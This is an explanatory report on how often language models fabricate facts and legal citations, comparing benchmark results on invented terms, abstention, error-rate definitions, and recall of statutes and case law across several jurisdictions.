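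The difference also limits what training can achieve. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 that it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. They suggest that associated hallucinations have too little in common internally for the model to learn a general rule.

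The study covers two small models and one-line factual statements, so its percentages will not apply to a current chatbot's long answer about a contract. Its results are consistent with the earlier work on recognition. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones when the model does not decline, and the best one they found had an AUROC of only 0.73. A model may have a good signal for a bylaw it has never encountered but a poor one for a wrong number it has attached to a famous rule. "Article 1062" for joint marital debts looks like the second case, because that number often appears near words about the property of spouses.

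### Questions that assume a thing exists

A false premise in a question can also make fabrication more likely. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) compared the question "What does X mean?", which assumes that X exists, with "Does the term X exist?", which does not, using 62,411 names of nonexistent things. Any information a model gives about such a thing is false by definition, so nobody has to look up the right answer.

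The researchers built the invented names from parts of real ones. To make a term, they replaced half the words of an existing term with other words, some of them blends. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Their legal terms include "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius". To name an event, place or creative work, they joined a recurring phrase to a specific one, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Human raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, although those of events, places and works were noticeably less specific.

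The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions on which the model did not abstain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each response, and its judgments agreed well with those of four people on a sample of 120. Six widely used open models were asked about every name. The table gives their rates for the 725 legal terms and for all names, with each of the 17 categories counting equally. The averages for legal terms are calculated from each model's rate.

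| Model | All names: does it exist? | All names: what does it mean? | Legal terms: does it exist? | Legal terms: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 28.8% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 37.8% | 87.7% |
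| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 41.0% |

Asking what a term means doubled the average rate, and the rate rose for every model. Gemma 3 raises the averages considerably, but without it they would still rise from about 10% to 23%. A likely reason is that people who ask what a term means are nearly always asking about a real one, so in ordinary text an explanation follows. Users can avoid this effect by first asking whether the thing exists, although the answer is also unreliable if the model confirms one invented name in six.

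The false premise cannot be the whole explanation. Questions about when or where something happened also assume that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 hallucinated on only 1.4% of the "when" questions and 4.0% of the "where" questions, less often than when asked whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that few dates or places would be plausible answers, whereas a term could mean almost anything. In further tests with about 1,000 terms, the model also hallucinated more on questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other concepts than on questions about dates and places. Many questions about law are just as open-ended, such as what a provision is for or how courts apply it.

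### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, most of them on smaller sets of names. The models one might expect to be more reliable often did worse. When asked what invented terms meant, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 51% of them, while the 8-billion version explained 26%. Qwen 3 models generally hallucinated less as their size increased to 14 billion parameters, but more again at 32 billion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two strongest models in the study, confirmed that an invented term existed only 2.8% of the time, but explained 35% of the terms when asked what they meant. For invented events, places and works, its rates for the two questions were almost the same, at about 29%.

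The contrast was sharpest for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On its low reasoning setting, it confirmed 4% of the invented terms and explained 55%. The share it explained fell to 41% on the medium setting, but that figure excludes about a fifth of its answers, which it ran out of space to finish. The study did not include a version of GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, so it cannot establish how much of the problem the reasoning causes.

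Training a model further on a specialised subject can reduce hallucination, but it does not do so reliably. SaulLM-7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on legal text, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral 7B itself. One of two medical models also did worse than its general counterpart, while the other, MedGemma, cut the rate from 90% to 47%. A lawyer who chooses a legal model because she expects it to recognise an invented term may be worse off than with a general one.

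### Rare concepts and errors inside abstentions

Few users ask about invented names such as "reversion nullius", so results on them matter more if models treat obscure real things the same way. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented names, rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in their text collection) and common real names (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of names, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare names and 0.322 with those on common names, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

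A model that readily explains invented terms will therefore probably also answer questions about obscure real terms when it should say it does not know. The correlation does not show how often those answers are wrong, because a model can answer correctly about a rare term. The comparison also includes no rare legal terms, because none of the real legal terms in the collection were rare enough.

Even an abstention can contain a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those (17% of the 64) contained something false or non-existent. When they asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", for instance, Qwen 3 8B replied that the event did not seem to be well documented, but added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Someone who asks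 about a non-existent article could receive a sensible warning followed by an invented account of the article next to it.

A low hallucination rate in this test does not always show good judgment. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models in the table abstained most often on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more often on common real ones. The test also excludes search. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain correctly on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that do produce some results. Most of the models tested are small, and the newest are Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, so the percentages do not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026.

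### Other questions that call for abstention

A model should also abstain for reasons other than an invented name. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have false premises, no known answer or missing information, and others are about events after the model's training. The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. Its main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A small model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

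Averaged over all the datasets, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The evidence for this is better than in PhantomBench, because the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. The decline may not hold for every kind of question, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of the datasets with false premises.

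The written reasoning often contained doubts that did not reach the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. A user who sees only the final answer would not learn of these doubts.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 at the same post-training stages where Huang and colleagues counted its confident errors. Imitation and preference training made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question, even though Huang and colleagues found that its confident errors increased. The two results are compatible because a model can learn to decline obviously unanswerable questions while becoming more confident in its false answers to ordinary ones. The final stage, which uses a right-or-wrong check, reduced abstention in one study and increased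 confident errors in the other.

When Kirichenko and colleagues added a simple instruction describing when not to answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. Some of the failures therefore come from how a developer sets up a chatbot. The researchers doubt that an instruction can repair a model's inability to reason about uncertainty. An instruction is also unlikely to help when a wrong article number produces the same internal signals as a correct one.

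## How error rates change with how well documented a topic is

A model usually gives fewer false answers when it declines more questions, even if its knowledge hasn't improved. Any comparison of error rates between famous and obscure subjects therefore depends on how the researchers counted declined questions.

### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions about legislation. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50. Their error rates depend on the total:

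| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 10/100 = 10% |
| questions the model attempted | 30/90 = 33% | 10/50 = 20% |
| questions the model did not get right | 30/40 = 75% | 10/60 = 17% |

The first rate is the chance that a question will lead to a false answer. The second matters more to a user who already has an answer, because she knows the model did not decline. The third measures bluffing, which is how often a model that failed to give the right answer gave a wrong one instead of declining. A very knowledgeable model can do badly on it. If a model got 90 questions right and 9 wrong and declined 1, the third rate would be 90%, although only one in eleven of its answers would be wrong.

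Researchers call all three a hallucination rate. Jung and Gonen used the first for their invented names. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second for one of its two rates. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test that the model-testing company Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, uses the third and includes partly right answers in the total. The same set of answers may therefore have a rate of 75% in one study and 30% in another.

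Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions. Models A and B tie on it, at 60 − 30 = 30 and 40 − 10 = 30. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a one-point penalty per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so A would score 60 − 90 = −30 and B would score 40 − 30 = 10. The heavier penalty suits people who act on legal answers without checking them.

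### Measuring documentation

The most direct measure of how well documented a topic is would be a count of how often it appears in a model's training text. Developers of the leading chatbots rarely publish that text, so researchers can usually make such counts only for open models. Counting a name misses documents that use a different name for the subject and includes documents about other subjects with the same name. A high count for a subject also doesn't mean that every fact about it is well documented. A tax code's name may appear a million times, while the number of one of its schedules appears only twice.

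Many researchers use data from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, to estimate how well documented a topic is. Page views measure how often people look a subject up, not how much has been written about it. A technical regulation may have a little-read Wikipedia page even though law firms have published hundreds of articles on it, and a news story can multiply a page's views for a week. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, counted views over six years to smooth out such spikes, and combined them with the page's length and number of external links.

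Robertson and colleagues combined seven measures of how well documented a subject is: page views, page length, links from other entries, neighbouring entries in Wikidata, identifiers in other databases, recorded facts and references. These measures reflect how much volunteers have recorded, and the researchers acknowledge that Wikidata covers topics, cultures and languages unevenly. They skipped any subject that lacked one of the seven figures, so the test probably left out some of the least documented subjects.

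### Popularity and accuracy

Two studies that first appeared in late 2022 found that language models answer more accurately about well-documented subjects. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. When the researchers retrained a model without some of them, its accuracy on the matching questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents caused the difference. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced a question set called PopQA and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Accuracy again rose with popularity, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

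Both studies measured accuracy, which does not distinguish a false answer from an abstention. Cheang and colleagues did count false answers and found more on unpopular subjects, but they tested only small models.

Robertson and colleagues tested longer answers from 25 models, the newest from 2025. Each model received ten sets of 150 questions about subjects drawn at random from Wikidata. A typical question asked for an overview of Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children. Models were told to decline if they did not know the subject well enough. Software used the Wikipedia description to check whether each answer was about the right subject, then looked for the three facts.

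Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in about 55% of the answers they attempted, and the larger commercial models did so in about 12%. The share of facts that were wrong or missing fell much less, from about 52% to about 27%. Roughly 40% of the larger models' responses had exactly one such fact. Not all of these are hallucinations, because the grading software counts an omitted fact as an error. Its ratings of whether an answer had the right subject also matched people's only about 79% of the time, but the gap between the two improvements is large. If legislation follows the same pattern, a capable model will rarely confuse one statute with another but will still often get a section wrong.

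The researchers also tried to predict each question's difficulty from the popularity of its subject and the kinds of fact it asked for. On questions held back for checking, the rank correlation between predicted difficulty and the models' scores was −0.40, where −1 would mean that the models always scored lower on the question predicted to be harder. This moderate correlation does not isolate the effect of popularity, because the prediction also used the kinds of fact, and the researchers had set its weights from models' earlier scores. An abstention also earned one point out of three, so a low score can reflect abstentions as well as errors.

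### Scientists and medical codes

Hu and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes because they are biased towards famous names. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and a final fact that ruled one of them out. In one, a physicist has several honours but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. They gave the questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, running each model at a lower and a higher level of reasoning.

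In all eight settings, the error rate was lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. It would have been higher if models simply preferred famous names. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% of the time otherwise. Error rates were also lower in every setting when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% for fame.

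The result rules out a simple attraction to famous names, but documentation may still make a difference, and the result may even be a sign that it helps. The deciding fact in the example is that Einstein did win the prize, and the more famous the wrong scientist is, the more likely a model is to know the fact that eliminates him. In all eight settings, models that knew the deciding fact about only one of the two scientists erred more often when the fact they didn't know was about the wrong scientist.

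With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about both scientists in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong association between a person and an award, institution or field can override the deciding fact. They did not measure how often these facts and associations appeared in training text, and their questions did not allow models to abstain.

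Medical codes seem to provide stronger evidence against the rule. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on hospital discharge notes. The models had to supply the code for each medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. A code counted as hallucinated if it was not in the catalogue's current American edition.

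When the models were told which phrases to code, 14% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist. How often the models invented a code for a concept had a correlation of only −0.04 with how common the concept was, so in a straight-line fit, frequency would explain less than 0.2% of the variation. The error rate also depends on how codes are counted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% of all codes did not exist, but 53% of distinct codes did not, because the model repeated real codes more often than invented ones.

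The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Born and colleagues counted how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge notes, not in training text. A hospital may record a patient's MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, in many notes without ever giving its SNOMED code, and a model can learn the code only from text that contains both. MCV and similar blood-test abbreviations were among the phrases for which the models most often invented codes. This kind of correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could miss a risk that falls steeply among the rarest concepts and then levels off.

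The correlation also covers only codes that do not exist, while most of the errors were real codes that did not match the answer key. In the same test, 14% of GPT-5.2's codes did not exist, 56% existed but did not match the key, and 30% matched. Some of the 56% may have been acceptable, because the key came partly from the researchers' own commercial software. These mismatches resemble the citation of Article 1062, which exists but concerns something else, rather than the invented Article 1300.

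The models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues think this is because general codes appear more often in training text.

### Topics in real conversations

People's questions are not a random sample of Wikidata, so Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, examined 400 real English chats, each with two requests and two responses. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%). Their broad definition includes responses that did not fit the request, which made up 85 of the 251. Another 157, about 20% of all responses, contradicted known facts.

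The rates were 60% for mathematics and for dates and times, 36% for medicine, 28% for finance and 0% for a group labeled "Philosophy, Definitions & Legal Concepts". The 0% is weak evidence that chatbots answer legal questions reliably, because the 24 topics had an average of only 17 chats each. If 10% of the chats on a topic contained a hallucination, a sample of 17 would contain none about one time in six. The group may also include chats unrelated to law, since GPT-4o named the topics from lists of characteristic words, and the list for this one includes "universe", "twins" and "sarcastic" as well as "legal" and "offense".

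The chats date from April to August 2023, and almost half of them were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The topics also don't measure how well documented a subject is. Arithmetic, for example, is among the best documented subjects, but a model has to calculate the answer to a new sum, and small models from 2023 often calculated badly.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when documentation is measured by how often a particular fact appears in the training text. The singleton rate is based on this count, and Kandpal and colleagues measured something close to it. Fame is only a rough guide to the count, and the frequency of a word in hospital notes is a worse one.

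The range of subjects also matters. All the scientists in Hu and colleagues' questions have their own Wikipedia pages. Differences in fame within such a group may have little effect on error rates, but the rate could be very different for someone mentioned in only one obituary.

A model that declines many questions about poorly documented topics can hide the effect of documentation on its error rate. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions about famous statutes right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. Of 100 questions about obscure statutes, it gets 10 right and 15 wrong, and declines 75. Errors are 15% of all questions in both cases, so a researcher who used that measure would conclude that documentation made no difference. As a share of attempted answers, errors rise from 16% to 60%, so a user who gets an answer about an obscure statute has good reason to distrust it.

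The evidence indicates that models answer fewer questions correctly when the facts are rare in their training text. How many of the other questions get false answers depends on how readily the model declines to answer. This rule does not cover questions that need calculation or a comparison of several facts, which a model can get wrong however well documented the facts are.

### Knowledge and abstention in current models

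In an older test by Robertson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of their responses. Llama declined 31% of the questions and described the wrong thing in 30%, while Gemma declined only 3% and described the wrong thing in 59%. By this measure, the two models had about the same knowledge, but Gemma misled its user nearly twice as often because it rarely declined to answer.

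GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both described the wrong thing in about 8% of the answers they attempted. But GPT-5 mini declined half the questions and GPT-5 only a tenth, so the larger model gave many more useful answers.

The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Soon after the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, which The Decoder attributed mainly to the model's accuracy.

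In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones. On the new version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones, assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

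| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high setting) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong as a share of not right) | 11% | about 69% |

These two models resemble the invented B and A. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but leaving aside partly right answers, about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Carbon. If Claude Fable 5.1 had declined every question it got wrong, its net score would have been 68 without any more correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so it cannot have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

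Artificial Analysis publishes its results for each domain on a colour scale that runs from the worst model in that domain to the best. The scale shows which models do better on law, but not whether models in general do worse on law than on health. A domain is also too broad to show how well documented a topic is, since law includes both constitutions and parking bylaws.

SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google revised from an earlier OpenAI test. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research institute, the original selection favoured questions that were difficult for GPT-4, so the results do not show how often models fail on ordinary questions. Politics is the largest topic, with 18% of the questions, and law is not listed as a topic. Google's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of its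 attempted answers that are right. By this measure, Model A would score 63% and Model B 53%. Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions that are right.

On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

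Epoch AI withdrew its old scores because they mixed knowledge with willingness to guess. The new scores measure knowledge better but are almost no help in estimating how often a model would mislead someone who asked in the usual way. To measure both, researchers could ask every question twice, with and without the instruction to guess. If a new model did better only when it was free to decline, the improvement would come from abstaining rather than from knowing more.

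### Documentation and what users know

People probably know little about many thinly documented subjects, because public knowledge of a subject depends on how much others have written about it. But some people know such subjects well, like a town clerk who knows an obscure parking bylaw by heart.

None of the studies described here measured both how well documented a topic was and what users knew about it. Ren and colleagues used conversations with real users but had no record of what those users knew. Hu and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues measured how prominent their subjects were, but wrote or generated the questions themselves. Page views cannot separate documentation from user knowledge, because they partly reflect public interest. If accuracy rises with page views, the cause could be the amount of text about a subject, but more readers will often know something about those same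 subjects.

To study users' knowledge and a topic's documentation together, researchers would have to ask people how much they knew about a subject before they saw the chatbot's answer, and count how often the fact in question appeared in the model's training text. They would also have to record whether the answer was right and whether the person believed it. Without such data, nobody can say how often the subjects users know little about are also ones on which the model is unreliable.

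## What models say about statutes and bills from memory

The tests described so far treat law as one domain among many, and none compares one statute with another. Other researchers have tested models on legislation alone, asking them to name the article that contains a rule, recite an article, or write a legal argument with citations.

### Why legislation is hard to recall

Article numbers follow almost no pattern, so a model has to memorise them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLaw*, measured how well ten models had memorised Chinese law. They collected every available version of China's 306 national statutes, 424 versions in all, and divided them into 64,849 entries. In one task they gave a model the text of a provision, with the name and version of the law, and asked for its number. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. The six models from outside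 China each scored about 24% or less. Averaged over the models, the share of answers with both the right article and the right paragraph was about a third of the share with the right article. The lowest-scoring model, o1, often failed by replying that it could not give the answer.

Drafters also reuse wording. China's 2023 law on the ecology of the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau opens with a sentence about strengthening protection and promoting sustainable development, and other statutes open similarly. A model that confuses two such provisions still produces text that sounds like the law. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's errors included articles assembled from unrelated provisions, small wording changes that altered the legal meaning, and provisions that do not exist.

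A model can still give the old text of a law after it has been amended, as in the example of the limitation period for civil claims. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recited an outdated version even though the question gave the date of the version required. An article that was in force for twenty years may appear in far more documents than the one that replaced it last spring. If an article has been repealed, the correct answer is that it no longer applies, but few documents may mention the repeal.

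Many statutes leave the details to regulations. A statute may require companies to report a data breach but let a ministry set the deadline, so the deadline is not in the statute. Guides for businesses often refer to the statute and the regulations together as "the law", so a model may not learn which of them contains a given rule.

Further training on law helps only partly. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite Chinese statutes and tested it on 1,988 questions. Only 38% of the statutes it cited had the right name, number and content, though GPT-4o and a much larger Llama model did worse. The measure is strict because it compares each citation with a reference answer, so it may reject a real, accurately quoted statute that the reference does not use.

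A model that is good at reciting laws is not always as good at applying them. Doubao ranked first at naming articles but seventh out of ten when Xu and colleagues asked the models to analyse 254 cases selected by China's Supreme People's Court. Across the ten models, though, better recall correlated with better analysis (0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs).

### A famous law and a less famous one

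Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared two laws on the same subject. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles, and a vast number of web pages discuss it. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law has 43 articles, is newer and gets much less attention. The benchmark has 60 questions about each law, all in both Arabic and English:

- 24 direct questions ask which article governs a matter, such as the transfer of data abroad.
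- 18 questions suggest an article and ask whether it governs a matter. Half of the suggestions are wrong.
- 18 trap questions ask for an article that does not exist.

In July 2026, Alrajeh put the questions to three models that anyone could use for free. Alrajeh instructed them to answer only from the articles of the named law, but allowed them to say that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

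| Model | Direct questions right, GDPR | Direct questions right, Saudi law | Responses with a fabricated citation, all GDPR questions | Responses with a fabricated citation, all Saudi questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

On direct questions alone, 60% to 77% of responses about the Saudi law contained a fabricated citation, compared with at most 6% for the GDPR. The rates over all questions are lower partly because they include yes-or-no questions, where accepting a wrong article did not count as fabrication.

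Asking in Arabic rather than English made no consistent difference. Nemotron answered 63% of the questions correctly in English and 58% in Arabic, while GPT-OSS answered 55% correctly in English and 64% in Arabic. Gemini scored 76% in English and 65% in Arabic, but gave too few responses for the gap to mean much. On the trap questions, the models fabricated an answer 30% of the time in English and 31% in Arabic.

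Alrajeh attributes the gap between the laws to the amount of training text about each. This is the most likely explanation, and it fits the earlier results on trivia questions, but the study did not count training documents. The Saudi law is also more recent and has been amended, so old copies contradict the current text. Two laws are too few to separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effects of age and amendment.

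### Traps, near misses and confidence

Some of the trap questions ask about an invented rule, such as an article that fixes compensation at 500 euros or limits storage to five years. Others ask where the Saudi law grants a right found in the GDPR, such as data portability, which lets people take their data to another provider. According to Alrajeh, the Saudi law has no such right. The models abstained correctly in 89% of responses to GDPR traps but only 50% of responses to Saudi traps, and they fabricated an answer in 48% of the Saudi responses.

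The models did worst on deadlines that appear in the Saudi regulations but not in the law itself, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach. When asked which article of the law sets such a deadline, they cited an article in six of nine responses. Those citations are false, but the error is milder than inventing a duty, because the deadline exists and a company that followed it would report on time.

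Another trap concerned Article 32 of the Saudi law, which an amendment repealed. Two of the four responses wrongly described what the article requires. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so the result shows that the error happens but not how often.

When a yes-or-no question suggested the wrong article, the models accepted it in 19% of 52 responses. They confirmed a correct suggestion only 58% of the time. Asking these models whether an article is the right one is therefore a poor way to check a citation.

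For Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, compared with at most 14% if the wrong articles had been picked at random, so the models' answers seem to reflect roughly where the law covers a subject. The most common error was to be off by one. The models also wrongly cited two articles repeatedly: Article 13, on the information a company must give people (12 times), and Article 7, on making a service conditional on consent (10 times).

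When a model cites the article next to the right one, a non-expert may miss the error even with the law open. Drafters group related subjects, so the neighboring article often deals with something similar, and a reader who glances at it may see familiar words and stop checking.

Alrajeh also found that in the 15 cases where the models wrongly placed a GDPR right in the Saudi law, they never gave it a GDPR article number. Alrajeh argues that a non-expert would have noticed a foreign number more easily. That is not true of these cases, because the rights are in GDPR Articles 20, 21 and 22, and the Saudi law also has articles with those numbers.

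The models' stated confidence gave no useful warning of fabrication. It averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. Of the fabrications, 91% came with a confidence of 0.8 or more.

The study is small. Alrajeh is its only author, and one person checked the correct answers. Limits on free use stopped the collection at 372 of 720 planned responses. Only 55 of these came from Gemini, about 26 of them on the Saudi law. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses should not favour either law, and the difference between the laws is too large to be due to chance. The rates may not apply to stronger models. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, 13 proprietary models almost never cited a section that does not exist, though that count excludes citations of a real but wrong section.

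### Statutes and precedents in the Japanese bar examination

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus 21 written questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, where the models could choose which laws and cases to cite. Each model answered every question under three kinds of prompt, producing 189 answers in total. A law school graduate checked each mention of a law or precedent against the real one. The models hallucinated 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) and 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%).

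The difference makes sense if textbooks, contracts and judgments repeat the main statutes constantly while most precedents appear in far fewer documents. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The 14.8% does not mean that models know Japanese law better than Saudi law. It is a percentage of all mentions, and a model writing an essay can keep citing the articles it knows best, whereas each of Alrajeh's questions required a particular article. The Japanese check was also narrower. If an answer gave only the number of a real article, the graduate seems to have passed it even when the article did not support the argument. Such a check would miss an error like citing Article 1062 for joint marital debts.

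One of the three prompts included the relevant statutes, so the 14.8% hallucination rate for laws does not measure memory alone. By the published counts, 27% of mentions of laws and precedents combined were hallucinated without the statutes and 15% with them. The rate for laws from memory is probably higher than 14.8%.

About 80% of the hallucinated mentions came from o3. When the prompt contained only the question, o3 made 236 across 21 answers, or about 11 per answer, while GPT-4o made 12 across 21 answers. But o3 also cited far more sources, 681 against 103, and the law faculty members who graded the answers gave it an average of 30 points out of 100, compared with 16 for GPT-4o.

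The share of false mentions ranged from 15% in administrative law to 41% in criminal procedure. These rates combine laws and precedents, so a subject can look worse just because answers about it cite more precedents. All three models are old, and the newest, o3, dates from April 2025.

### American case law since 2024

The best-known figures on legal hallucination are older still and concern court decisions, not statutes. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. On questions whose answers they could check against records, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models rarely declined to answer, and the study included those refusals in the total but did not count them as hallucinations.

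Legal databases do not record the answers to some questions, such as what a case's central holding is. For these questions, Dahl and colleagues asked a model twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the resulting rates are minimums. GPT-4's hallucination rate on the central holding was 60% even for Supreme Court cases.

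Over all the checkable questions and models, hallucinations were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, the lowest level. The pattern did not hold for every question, as GPT-4's rates show:

| Question to GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
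| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of court level because the question included the citation. A citation to a Supreme Court case identifies the court, but a citation to a lower-court case still leaves 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts to choose from. The order is reversed in the last row.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other gives better evidence about the effect of documentation. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by their position in the network of citations between decisions, and for every model except Llama 2, hallucinations fell sharply among roughly the top 10%. Hallucinations were least common for cases from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest cases. A court's prestige was a less reliable predictor of accuracy. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit,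 which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

False premises also misled most of the models. GPT-4 supplied details 69% of the time when asked about a dissent by a Supreme Court justice who had not dissented. When asked what year a decision was overruled, it gave a year for 53% of decisions that had never been overruled. Llama 2 almost never accepted these premises, but it often rejected them by falsely claiming that the case or the justice did not exist.

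People without legal training may be especially likely to ask such questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about people who represent themselves in court, suggests that everyday wording and popular misconceptions could lead to more hallucinations, but it treats this as a plausible assumption and doesn't test it. It also notes that models have improved greatly since Dahl and colleagues' study, although false citations still reach court filings.

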